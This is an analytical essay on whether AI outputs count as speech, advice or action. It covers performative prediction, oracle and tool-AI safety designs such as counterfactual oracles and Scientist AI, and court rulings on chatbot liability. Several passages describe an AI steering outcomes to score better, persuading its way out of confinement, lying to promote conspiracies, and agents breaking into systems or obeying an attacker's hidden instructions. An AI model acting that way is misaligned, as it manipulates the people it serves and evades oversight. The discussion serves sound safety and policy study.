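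Another test is reliance, meaning whether the reader depends on the advice and has no practical way to check it. This test fits the experimental evidence best, since people resisted wrong advice much better when they could find out that it was wrong. Giving people a way to check advice before they act, such as a trial run of a database change, would also reduce this reliance without restricting anyone's speech. But people rely most on the products that are usually right, so a strict rule would burden the best products most. Discouraging reliance in general can also lead people to reject correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice and found that one interface made users more sceptical without making them better at spotting errors. They overrode wrong advice more often (44% of the time instead of 35%) but followed correct advice less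 often (68% instead of 77%).

The third possibility is to govern the method of influence, for instance by forbidding a model to deceive or to invent evidence. The model can still discuss any topic, and the rule can work, at least when the model's developer wants it to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting them. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders can check for covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

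However, a rule about method does not address sincere mistakes, and a list of forbidden phrases would miss a model that persuades with many plausible claims. Accuracy is a better target than tone because participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were poor at judging accuracy for themselves.

The tests work better together than separately. A ban on deception puts little burden on an honest developer and can apply to every conversation. Extra precautions make sense where the stakes are high and the reader can't easily check the output. That would include Ana's payment and advice to change who can see customer data, but exclude nearly all small talk, recipes and opinions about films. In addition to any warning from Ana's agent about where the account number came from, her bank could compare the name on the account with the supplier's before releasing the money.

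## Predictions that change what they predict

Ana's bank can check the account number in her agent's summary because the true number doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. A forecast is harder to check when publishing it changes the outcome. If an AI predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The forecast then looks correct, and the AI's developer may see nothing to fix.

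Forecasts like this are a problem for an old proposal to make powerful AI safe by building systems that only answer questions and leave all action to people.

### Oracles and tools

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", a definition that treats answering as a kind of acting. They were considering systems more intelligent than people, and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

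Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, went further the same year. He thought people usually imagined an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, and proposed "tool AI", which would have no goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reproduces this part of his argument, gives Google Maps as the example. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, but has no goal that would lead it to trick a driver who prefers another route.

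Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to the user, including the action's likely consequences. By this definition, Google Maps isn't an agent even when drivers choose to follow its route, because it doesn't drive the route itself.

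Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, replied that explaining a plan also involves selection, because a complicated plan has many possible explanations and the program needs a rule for picking one. If the rule favours explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs, the program has to predict how the user will react to each one and choose accordingly. A commenter on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, raised the related danger that an oracle built to be right, and able to predict the effect of its own answers, could issue self-fulfilling prophecies.

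Yudkowsky's objection is weak against a map with a fixed display but much stronger against a system that writes free text, because that system can describe the same plan in many ways.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that AI tools will become agents, partly because economic competition will push companies to remove human reviewers. If a reviewer accounts for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Gwern also thinks that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to study and how long to spend on a problem. The economic prediction has held up well, since companies have connected chatbots to email accounts and payment systems. The argument about learning uses a very broad notion of action, which includes choosing which part of an image to examine, even though that need not change anything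 outside the computer.

Gwern also uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, against him. The app doesn't steer any cars, but so many drivers follow its suggested routes that it changes the traffic it has to predict, and can make driving in an area much worse. Gwern calls these drivers "appendages" of the tool.

### The bank run

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a lender that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

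Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.1. At 0.5 or above, they panic and the chance is 0.99. The newspaper scores the AI by squared error. If $p$ is the forecast and $f$ is the resulting chance of a run, the expected error is

$$f(1-p)^2 + (1-f)p^2.$$

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected squared error |
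|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.162 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.99 for a bank run are both correct, because each matches the chance of a run once people have read it. But the 0.99 forecast has about a ninth of the expected error, since an almost certain event is easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded only for low error therefore does better by publishing 0.99 and causing the run.

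Perdomo and colleagues have a term for each kind of success. They write $\theta$ for a model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of outcomes that results from using the model, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for its error on an example $Z$. A model is performatively stable if

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

In words, no other model would predict better in the world that this model has produced. A model is performatively optimal if

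$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

Here each candidate is judged in the world it would produce. In the bank example, the only parameter is the published forecast. Both 0.1 and 0.99 are stable, but only 0.99 is optimal.

Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once people have read it. Suppose a forecast of 0.5 or more prompts the central bank to step in, which cuts the chance of a run to 0.1, while a lower forecast leaves it at 0.9. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both predictions that falsify themselves and those that make themselves come true. A warning can succeed by falsifying itself. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

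A reward for accuracy can also favour an inaccurate forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. In their version of the bank example, the chance of a run rises gradually with the forecast, and the honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, however, the best forecast is 100%, which would raise the chance of a run to only 94.6%. Its expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 90%. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it frightens more depositors, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

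Squared error shares this problem with every scoring rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence. For each of these rules, Oesterheld and colleagues show that there are situations in which the only honest forecast does not get the best score. In their simulations with a rule equivalent to squared error, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. For questions with two possible outcomes, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as they like, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even a rule that always gave the best score to an honest forecast would not settle which forecast the newspaper should publish, because 0.1 and 0.99 are both honest.

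### Having an effect and selecting for it

A newspaper can end up publishing a 0.99 probability of a bank run because the developer regularly retrains the forecasting model on recent outcomes. Suppose a data error produces a first forecast of 0.6. Depositors panic, the model learns from the resulting runs, and its forecasts settle at 0.99. If the error had produced 0.4 instead, the forecasts would have settled at 0.1. The developer only fitted the model to the latest outcomes and never compared a world with runs to one without.

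In the other, the developer publishes forecasts from several versions of the model and keeps the version with the lowest error. This procedure picks 0.99 because of how the forecast affects depositors, even if the developer doesn't realise this. The depositors lose their money either way, but a procedure that selects for effects will also favour anything else that makes runs more certain, such as more alarming wording.

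A 2023 review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also with the main title *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes between a model reducing its error by "learning" the patterns in the data and by "steering" people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The review also discusses "performative power", a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions, which requires that the platform have an audience.

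Retraining often ends at a stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will if the error function is well behaved and a small change to the model has only a small effect on the world. The bank example breaks the second condition, because a tiny change near 0.5 makes depositors panic, yet retraining still settles. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to algorithms that learn as they go and whose average performance catches up with that of the best fixed choice. These results are reassuring about error, but they don't establish that the world at the stable point is a good one.

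Checking forecasts against outcomes won't reveal whether a predictor is shaping the events it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can do so and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. An auditor with only the newspaper's forecasts and the record of bank runs would rate the model that causes runs above the one that doesn't. To tell them apart, the auditor would need to know what happens when the newspaper publishes something else, or how the developer chose the model.

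A prediction is "performative" if it has an effect, whether or not anybody selected it for that effect. Chen's causal test of an action is similarly based on what an output changes, regardless of how the output came about. Karnofsky, by contrast, would not call the newspaper's AI an agent as long as it only reports its calculations. Gwern sees some degree of agency in any choice that helps a system do its job, and uses the example of the drivers to argue that there is no firm boundary between a program and the world it affects.

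### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst case, in which the oracle is an agent that maximises its reward, its answers are its actions, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from confinement. Their remedy, the counterfactual oracle, is still an agent, but its reward does not depend on how its answers affect readers.

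After each question, the system occasionally hides the answer from everyone at random, which they call an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before people read the answer. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the answer and $S$ is a scoring rule such as squared error with the sign reversed. The oracle earns the most by answering $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. An answer that causes a bank run earns nothing extra, because depositors never see the answers that count.

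This removes the selection, but the forecast still affects the outcome. If the chance of a bank run without any forecast is 0.1, the oracle answers 0.1 and depositors stay calm. If the bank is already shaky and the chance is 0.6, it answers 0.6. Publishing that answer raises the chance to 0.99, so the forecast makes a run almost certain and is also wrong.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this kind of error with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict without error what each company would earn if nobody read the forecast, but its published forecasts were still wrong. For a company that would have earned 6, the network predicted 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast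 of 10.5 would have stayed correct after publication, but the network's training did not reward it.

The design also has practical limits. The automatic process must be able to measure the outcome and must be secure against tampering. To ask whether a medical treatment works, researchers must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. They also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. An erasure can also hide a warning of a disaster. *Counterfactual Planning* avoids this problem by having erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. The answer then depends on how well that imagined world represents one in which nobody reads the answer.

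Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that people have judged safe. This keeps the oracle from writing a persuasive plea for its release, but answering "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail is still enough to start a run on it. They acknowledge that the design does worst on questions where predicting an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

### Scientist AI

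The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025. The counterfactual oracle has a reward that doesn't depend on how readers respond, while Scientist AI is supposed to have no reward for any consequences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version.

Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. The data record most text as something a particular person said. If a bank's chairman says the bank is sound, the training data record that he said so, and the Predictor separately estimates how likely it is that the bank is sound. This is meant to make the Predictor explain people's goals and lies instead of imitating them.

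Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This rules out keeping whichever version had the lowest error after its forecasts were published, which many companies would consider ordinary quality control. Developers can use what happened after a forecast only as one more observation in the data for a later training run. The Predictor may still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own forecasts.

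Bengio and colleagues thus attribute agency to a system that selects its outputs for their effects, but not to one whose outputs merely have effects. By this standard, many chatbots have some agency even without tools, because their developers trained them on human raters' reactions to their answers.

For the bank, the software around the Predictor would look for a forecast $q$ that stays correct after publication:

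$$q = Q(\text{run} \mid do(\text{publish } q)),$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate. Both 0.1 and 0.99 satisfy this equation. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which deals with questions that have several consistent answers, notes that in this design the choice arises outside the Predictor, in the surrounding software. Bengio and colleagues call that software the scaffold and require it to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

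The scaffold also has a guardrail that uses the Predictor to compare the risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it. If the chance of a run is 0.1 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 0.99 moves the odds from 9 to 1 against a run to 99 to 1 in favour, an 891-fold increase. Any sensible limit on that increase would block the forecast, while publishing a forecast of 0.1 leaves the odds unchanged.

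The system as a whole therefore selects forecasts for their effects, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this when they call the guarded Predictor "intentionally consequence-sensitive". Its advantage over a forecaster rewarded for accuracy is that someone wrote down the criterion and can be held responsible for it. A newspaper that publishes a forecast of 0.1 because it keeps depositors calm is also steering them, but its readers can find out and object.

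The harder question is whether training would really produce a Predictor without hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \leq C \times R.$$

They group untrained Predictors by how well each fits the data, and define $R$ as the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is a limit on how much training can increase that share. They argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be $10^{-20000}$.

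The proof is simple if one accepts its premises, but they are its weak point. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute $C$ or $R$ in practice, and that the theorem does not assume independence. A Predictor's mistakes may well be related, since one false belief about which remarks harm patients could affect thousands of judgements. The argument also helps little with the bank, where a single forecast can do the damage. It does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data.

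Consequence-invariance also has gaps. Bengio and colleagues' mathematical version requires the Predictor to treat two futures alike if they are mirror images and equally likely beforehand. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the forecast. An invariant Predictor can't push the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. But it could push the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. A run and a calm week at the bank are hardly mirror images, so the mathematical condition may not exclude a preference between them.

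The guardrail is based on the assumption that saying nothing is the cautious option. But if the newspaper publishes a forecast every Friday, skipping one could frighten depositors. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer carries risk need a separate analysis.

Much of the design also remains to be built. The 2026 paper gives requirements for sorting text into facts and claims but no finished method. It acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to verify consequence-invariance from a Predictor's answers alone.

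People may also use a Predictor to control an agent. *AI Safety* (2026), which discusses Scientist AI as one part of a larger system of safeguards, describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before allowing the installation, another program compares the Predictor's forecast of the consequences with fixed safety limits. The forecast works like an approval in a permission gate. If the forecast is too optimistic, a harmful patch goes through, even though nobody trained the Predictor to favour that result.

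## How courts, statutes and company policies classify outputs

A court usually has to classify an AI system's output after somebody has been harmed, and in the United States the question is often whether the output is speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, and judges apply it to lawsuits for damages as well as to statutes. A law that targets the content of a chatbot's answer has to pass a demanding test if the answer is speech, but the test is much easier to pass, or doesn't apply at all, if the answer is conduct or a product.

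### Advice to be obeyed and code that acts

*CFTC v. Vartuli* concerned a trading system called Recurrence, which Anthony Vartuli's company sold from 1989, first as a book and then as software, according to Stavin. Customers loaded market prices for currency futures into a computer, and the program signaled when to buy and sell. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, charged the sellers with failing to register as trading advisers. The sellers argued that the program's signals were speech and that nobody should have to register before speaking.

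The sellers lost that argument in *Commodity Futures Trading Comm'n v. Vartuli* (2000), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The same court's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) explained the reasoning. The sellers had told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing" and intended them to act mechanically, "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". Signals used that way did not serve the purposes of the First Amendment, even though they consisted of words. The judges accepted that some customers would ignore the marketing and treat the signals as advice, and that for those customers the signals might well have been speech. But the regulator could still require registration for the use the sellers had intended.

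*Corley* concerned DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program on his website, and film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law against distributing such tools. Corley argued that code instructs a computer just as a recipe instructs a cook.

The judges agreed that code can be speech, because programmers read it and learn from it, just as a recipe is speech even though following it requires an oven. But a recipe produces nothing until a person understands it, decides to use it and starts cooking, while code can make a computer act at once, and a person may only have to click. The judges therefore treated code as partly speech and partly function. The government may regulate the function if it has a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. On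 that basis the court upheld an order that stopped Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it.

The opinion also responds to a commentator who had argued that "functionality" is only a stand-in for harm and hides everything that has to happen between publishing a program and somebody misusing it. Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge, accepted that it was a stand-in for the consequences of use. But he thought the link to those consequences was close enough in this case, because once a program like DeCSS is online, the only rational assumption is that people will use it. A developer whose chatbot gives thousands of people the same wrong answer can similarly predict that people will act on it, though each of them has to read the answer first.

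### An answer, a command and a careless click

By *Corley*'s reasoning, a chatbot's ordinary answer is like a recipe. If it tells a user how to reset a database, nothing happens until the user understands it and acts. Under *Vartuli*, how the company sells the product also matters. A chatbot that comes with a warning to check its answers offers advice. An investment assistant whose maker tells customers to place every trade it suggests, without thinking, looks much more like Recurrence, the trading program in *Vartuli*.

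The experiments in which people accepted an AI's wrong answers without much scrutiny would not decide the question under *Vartuli*, because the court considered what the sellers said and intended, not how many customers obeyed. A company could therefore keep its speech protection by printing a warning that it knows most people ignore. That seems too generous to the company, and a court might disregard the warning if the rest of the product encouraged people not to think.

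An agent's command is easier to classify. *Corley* reads *Vartuli* as distinguishing a programmer's communication to a user, which the First Amendment may protect, from communication to a computer, which it never protects. When a model generates a tool call that deletes a file, the recipient is the harness, which is software. The text might still inform a programmer who later reads it in a log, but a rule about deleting files would regulate what the call does.

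Suppose the harness first shows the command to a user, who clicks "approve" without reading it. In *Corley*, the judges recognised that DeCSS does nothing until somebody runs it, but held that such a "momentary intercession of human action" does not turn code into a recipe. By the same reasoning, an unread approval would not turn the agent's command into advice. The user acted without comprehending the command, and *Corley* lists comprehension and decision-making as well as action. A careful approval is harder to classify, because the user has read the command and made a decision, but software still carries it out.

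The click may greatly affect who is responsible, but that is a separate question. Both decisions also concerned software that people had written. Nobody chooses the individual words of a chatbot's reply, and a judge in Florida had to decide whether those words can still be speech.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose bots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. Garcia gave the US Senate a copy of the judge's order with her own account of the case in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025).

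The company argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims of this kind against media and technology companies, including claims that speech had led a minor to suicide. It also argued that users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sets out both arguments and finds extensive precedent for the first. Garcia replied, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), that the First Amendment protects speech, not a chatbot's predicted text. She argued that even if the text were speech, the First Amendment would not protect harmful output of this type.

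Conway first considered whose rights were at stake. A chatbot is not a person and has no rights of its own, but the company could rely on its users' rights, much as a beer seller in an earlier case could assert the rights of the young men a state law barred it from selling to.

The remaining question was whether the output was speech at all. The company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway thought the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, so the company needed to show how a chatbot resembles them.

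Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. If a platform's owners write a program to remove posts that support some position, the program carries out their expressive choice. If they instead tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", Barrett wondered whether any human being has made such a choice. Conway found Character.AI closer to the second case and was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that its output is speech, though she did not hold that it isn't. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls this a "punt".

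Free-speech advocates objected to the order. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) calls the judge's approach unduly narrow and her reliance on Barrett misplaced. AEI warned that a final ruling against speech protection would deter companies from developing generative AI if other courts followed it. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer pointed out that the order refers to the output as "expressions". In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech and not conduct, and that the alternative is the government deciding which outputs an AI may give.

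The advocates have the better argument on the narrow question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. *Corley* holds that instructions are speech because they convey information, and a chatbot's answer conveys information to its reader whether or not a person composed it. But *Corley* does not bind a court in Florida, and the court that decided it assumed a programmer with something to communicate. Garcia's side also has a good reason to resist, because if every output had full protection, a company could sell a system that produces statements no human would take responsibility for, and nobody would be accountable for the harm.

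But speech protection has never been that complete. *Corley* cites decisions that denied protection to instructions for building an explosive device and for breaking tax law, and one that protected a magazine's instructions for a dangerous sex act. A court could accept that a chatbot's output is speech and then ask whether the output falls under an exception. That question seems more useful than whether predicted words are speech in general.

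Conway's ruling on product liability has more practical consequences. Under Florida law, the maker of a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it wasn't careless, but courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. Conway followed an earlier case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim was about its design and not about any idea in it.

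Conway made the same distinction for Character.AI, treating the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

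The line is clear for an age check, which a company can add without changing any reply. It is much less clear for human mannerisms, because they are part of the replies. A claimant can describe nearly any bad answer as the result of how the company trained the model. A judge who accepts all such descriptions will make companies liable for ideas after all, but one who rejects them will exclude from liability the design choices that matter most in a chatbot.

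The ruling also bears on who is responsible when one company's model runs inside another's product. Conway let Garcia pursue the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and substantially helped integrate it. Supplying similar technology that was already public would not have been enough.

No higher court reviewed the order. A company whose motion to dismiss fails in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, and Conway refused permission. The parties settled in January 2026. According to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, the settlement was reportedly part of a package covering similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. The order remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations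 were true.

### The Florida State University suits

Later cases against OpenAI have concerned causation and duty as well as speech. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company over ChatGPT's conversations with him. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

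The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University go further because the victims were not the chatbot's users. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In August 2026 a survivor filed another federal suit, against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

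OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Neither report mentions a ruling on these arguments, so *Garcia* remains the fullest judicial discussion of them.

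Precedent helps OpenAI. Conway's own order cites cases in which courts refused to treat the ideas in video games as products after players had killed people. A murderer's decision also breaks the chain of causation far more than a clerk's decision to trust a summary. But unlike a video game, a chatbot can receive a description of its user's plans, and its replies depend on what the user has typed. If the gunman revealed enough in those conversations, the widow can argue that OpenAI's system received warning signs and answered anyway. The strength of that argument depends on what the conversations contained and what OpenAI's monitoring could have detected. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian (2026) considers liability possible in cases like this.

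State governments have instead accused OpenAI of unlawful business practices. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and in September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated complaints, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares with earlier claims against Meta over social media. A consumer-protection claim can target what a company told its customers about a chatbot, so the court may not need to decide whether the chatbot's words were speech or action.

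### Whose act it is

The AI agent in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity plainly acts. It is an optional feature of Perplexity's browser, Comet, and can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and won a preliminary order against the agent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. It thought Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws, as Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports. In September the court left that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

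On this view, the user visits the site and the agent is the tool they use to do it, like any other browser. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Crocker (2026) welcomes this as a commonsense reading of the law in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn’t Violate*. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. That may overstate the ruling, which is preliminary and concerns hacking laws.

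The ruling works well when a user asks for a pair of shoes and the agent buys them. It gives less guidance when an agent does something nobody asked for. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, concludes from the ruling that a person always does the accessing, and that the hard part is identifying that person. He wrote shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. Those cases had no customer to hold responsible, so the most likely candidates were the people who set up the tests. If an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions, the attacker, the user who started the agent and the company that built it are all candidates.

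A Canadian tribunal had already rejected the idea that a chatbot might be responsible for itself. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied after his flight and did not receive the reduction.

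In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt. Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on that site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link in the chatbot's answer, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

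The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and suffers a loss as a result. The airline had set up the chatbot to answer customers, and a customer had believed its answer. The tribunal did not have to decide whether that answer was an action or whether a chatbot can make a promise. The same reasoning would apply to the shop whose model tells a customer that an order qualifies for a refund.

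*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, citing the terms of its contract without giving the tribunal a copy. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was also easy to defend, because the airline was the obvious authority on its own policy. It would have been harder to defend if the same chatbot had given medical advice. But the central point, that a company can't disown an answer by attributing it to its software, doesn't depend on any of these details.

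### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act of 2024, like the OECD, defines an AI system by outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Forecasts, chat replies and commands to machines all count, so the definition doesn't require classifying them as speech or conduct. It only determines which systems the Act covers. A company's obligations then depend mainly on the system's purpose and the risk it creates.

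One rule applies to influence itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Several things have to be true together:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting what a person or group does.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
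- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The text does not require a tool call or any software that carries out the decision. The ban protects a person's own choice, so the company can't defend itself just by saying that the person chose. The third condition is close to the definition of an effect as something that would not have happened without the output, and it may be hard to prove for any one user.

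The ban also does not cover many things, including honest mistakes such as the wrong advice at Meta. The sellers of Recurrence openly asked customers to stop thinking, which is not obviously a deceptive technique. A chatbot that persuades by making a large number of claims may not use any trick that a regulator could identify.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, deals with influence on a larger scale. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories always to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large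 populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. So the code covers persuasion by argument if somebody uses it strategically and widely enough, whereas Article 5 requires a manipulative technique but can protect a single person.

### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose differently

AI companies also classify outputs in the frameworks they publish for managing severe risks. These frameworks identify the capabilities a company must test for and the capability level at which it must add safeguards. Unlike a permission gate, they govern whether and how a company releases a model rather than individual outputs.

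The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and low for the other three. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

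OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It planned to address persuasion through its published rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

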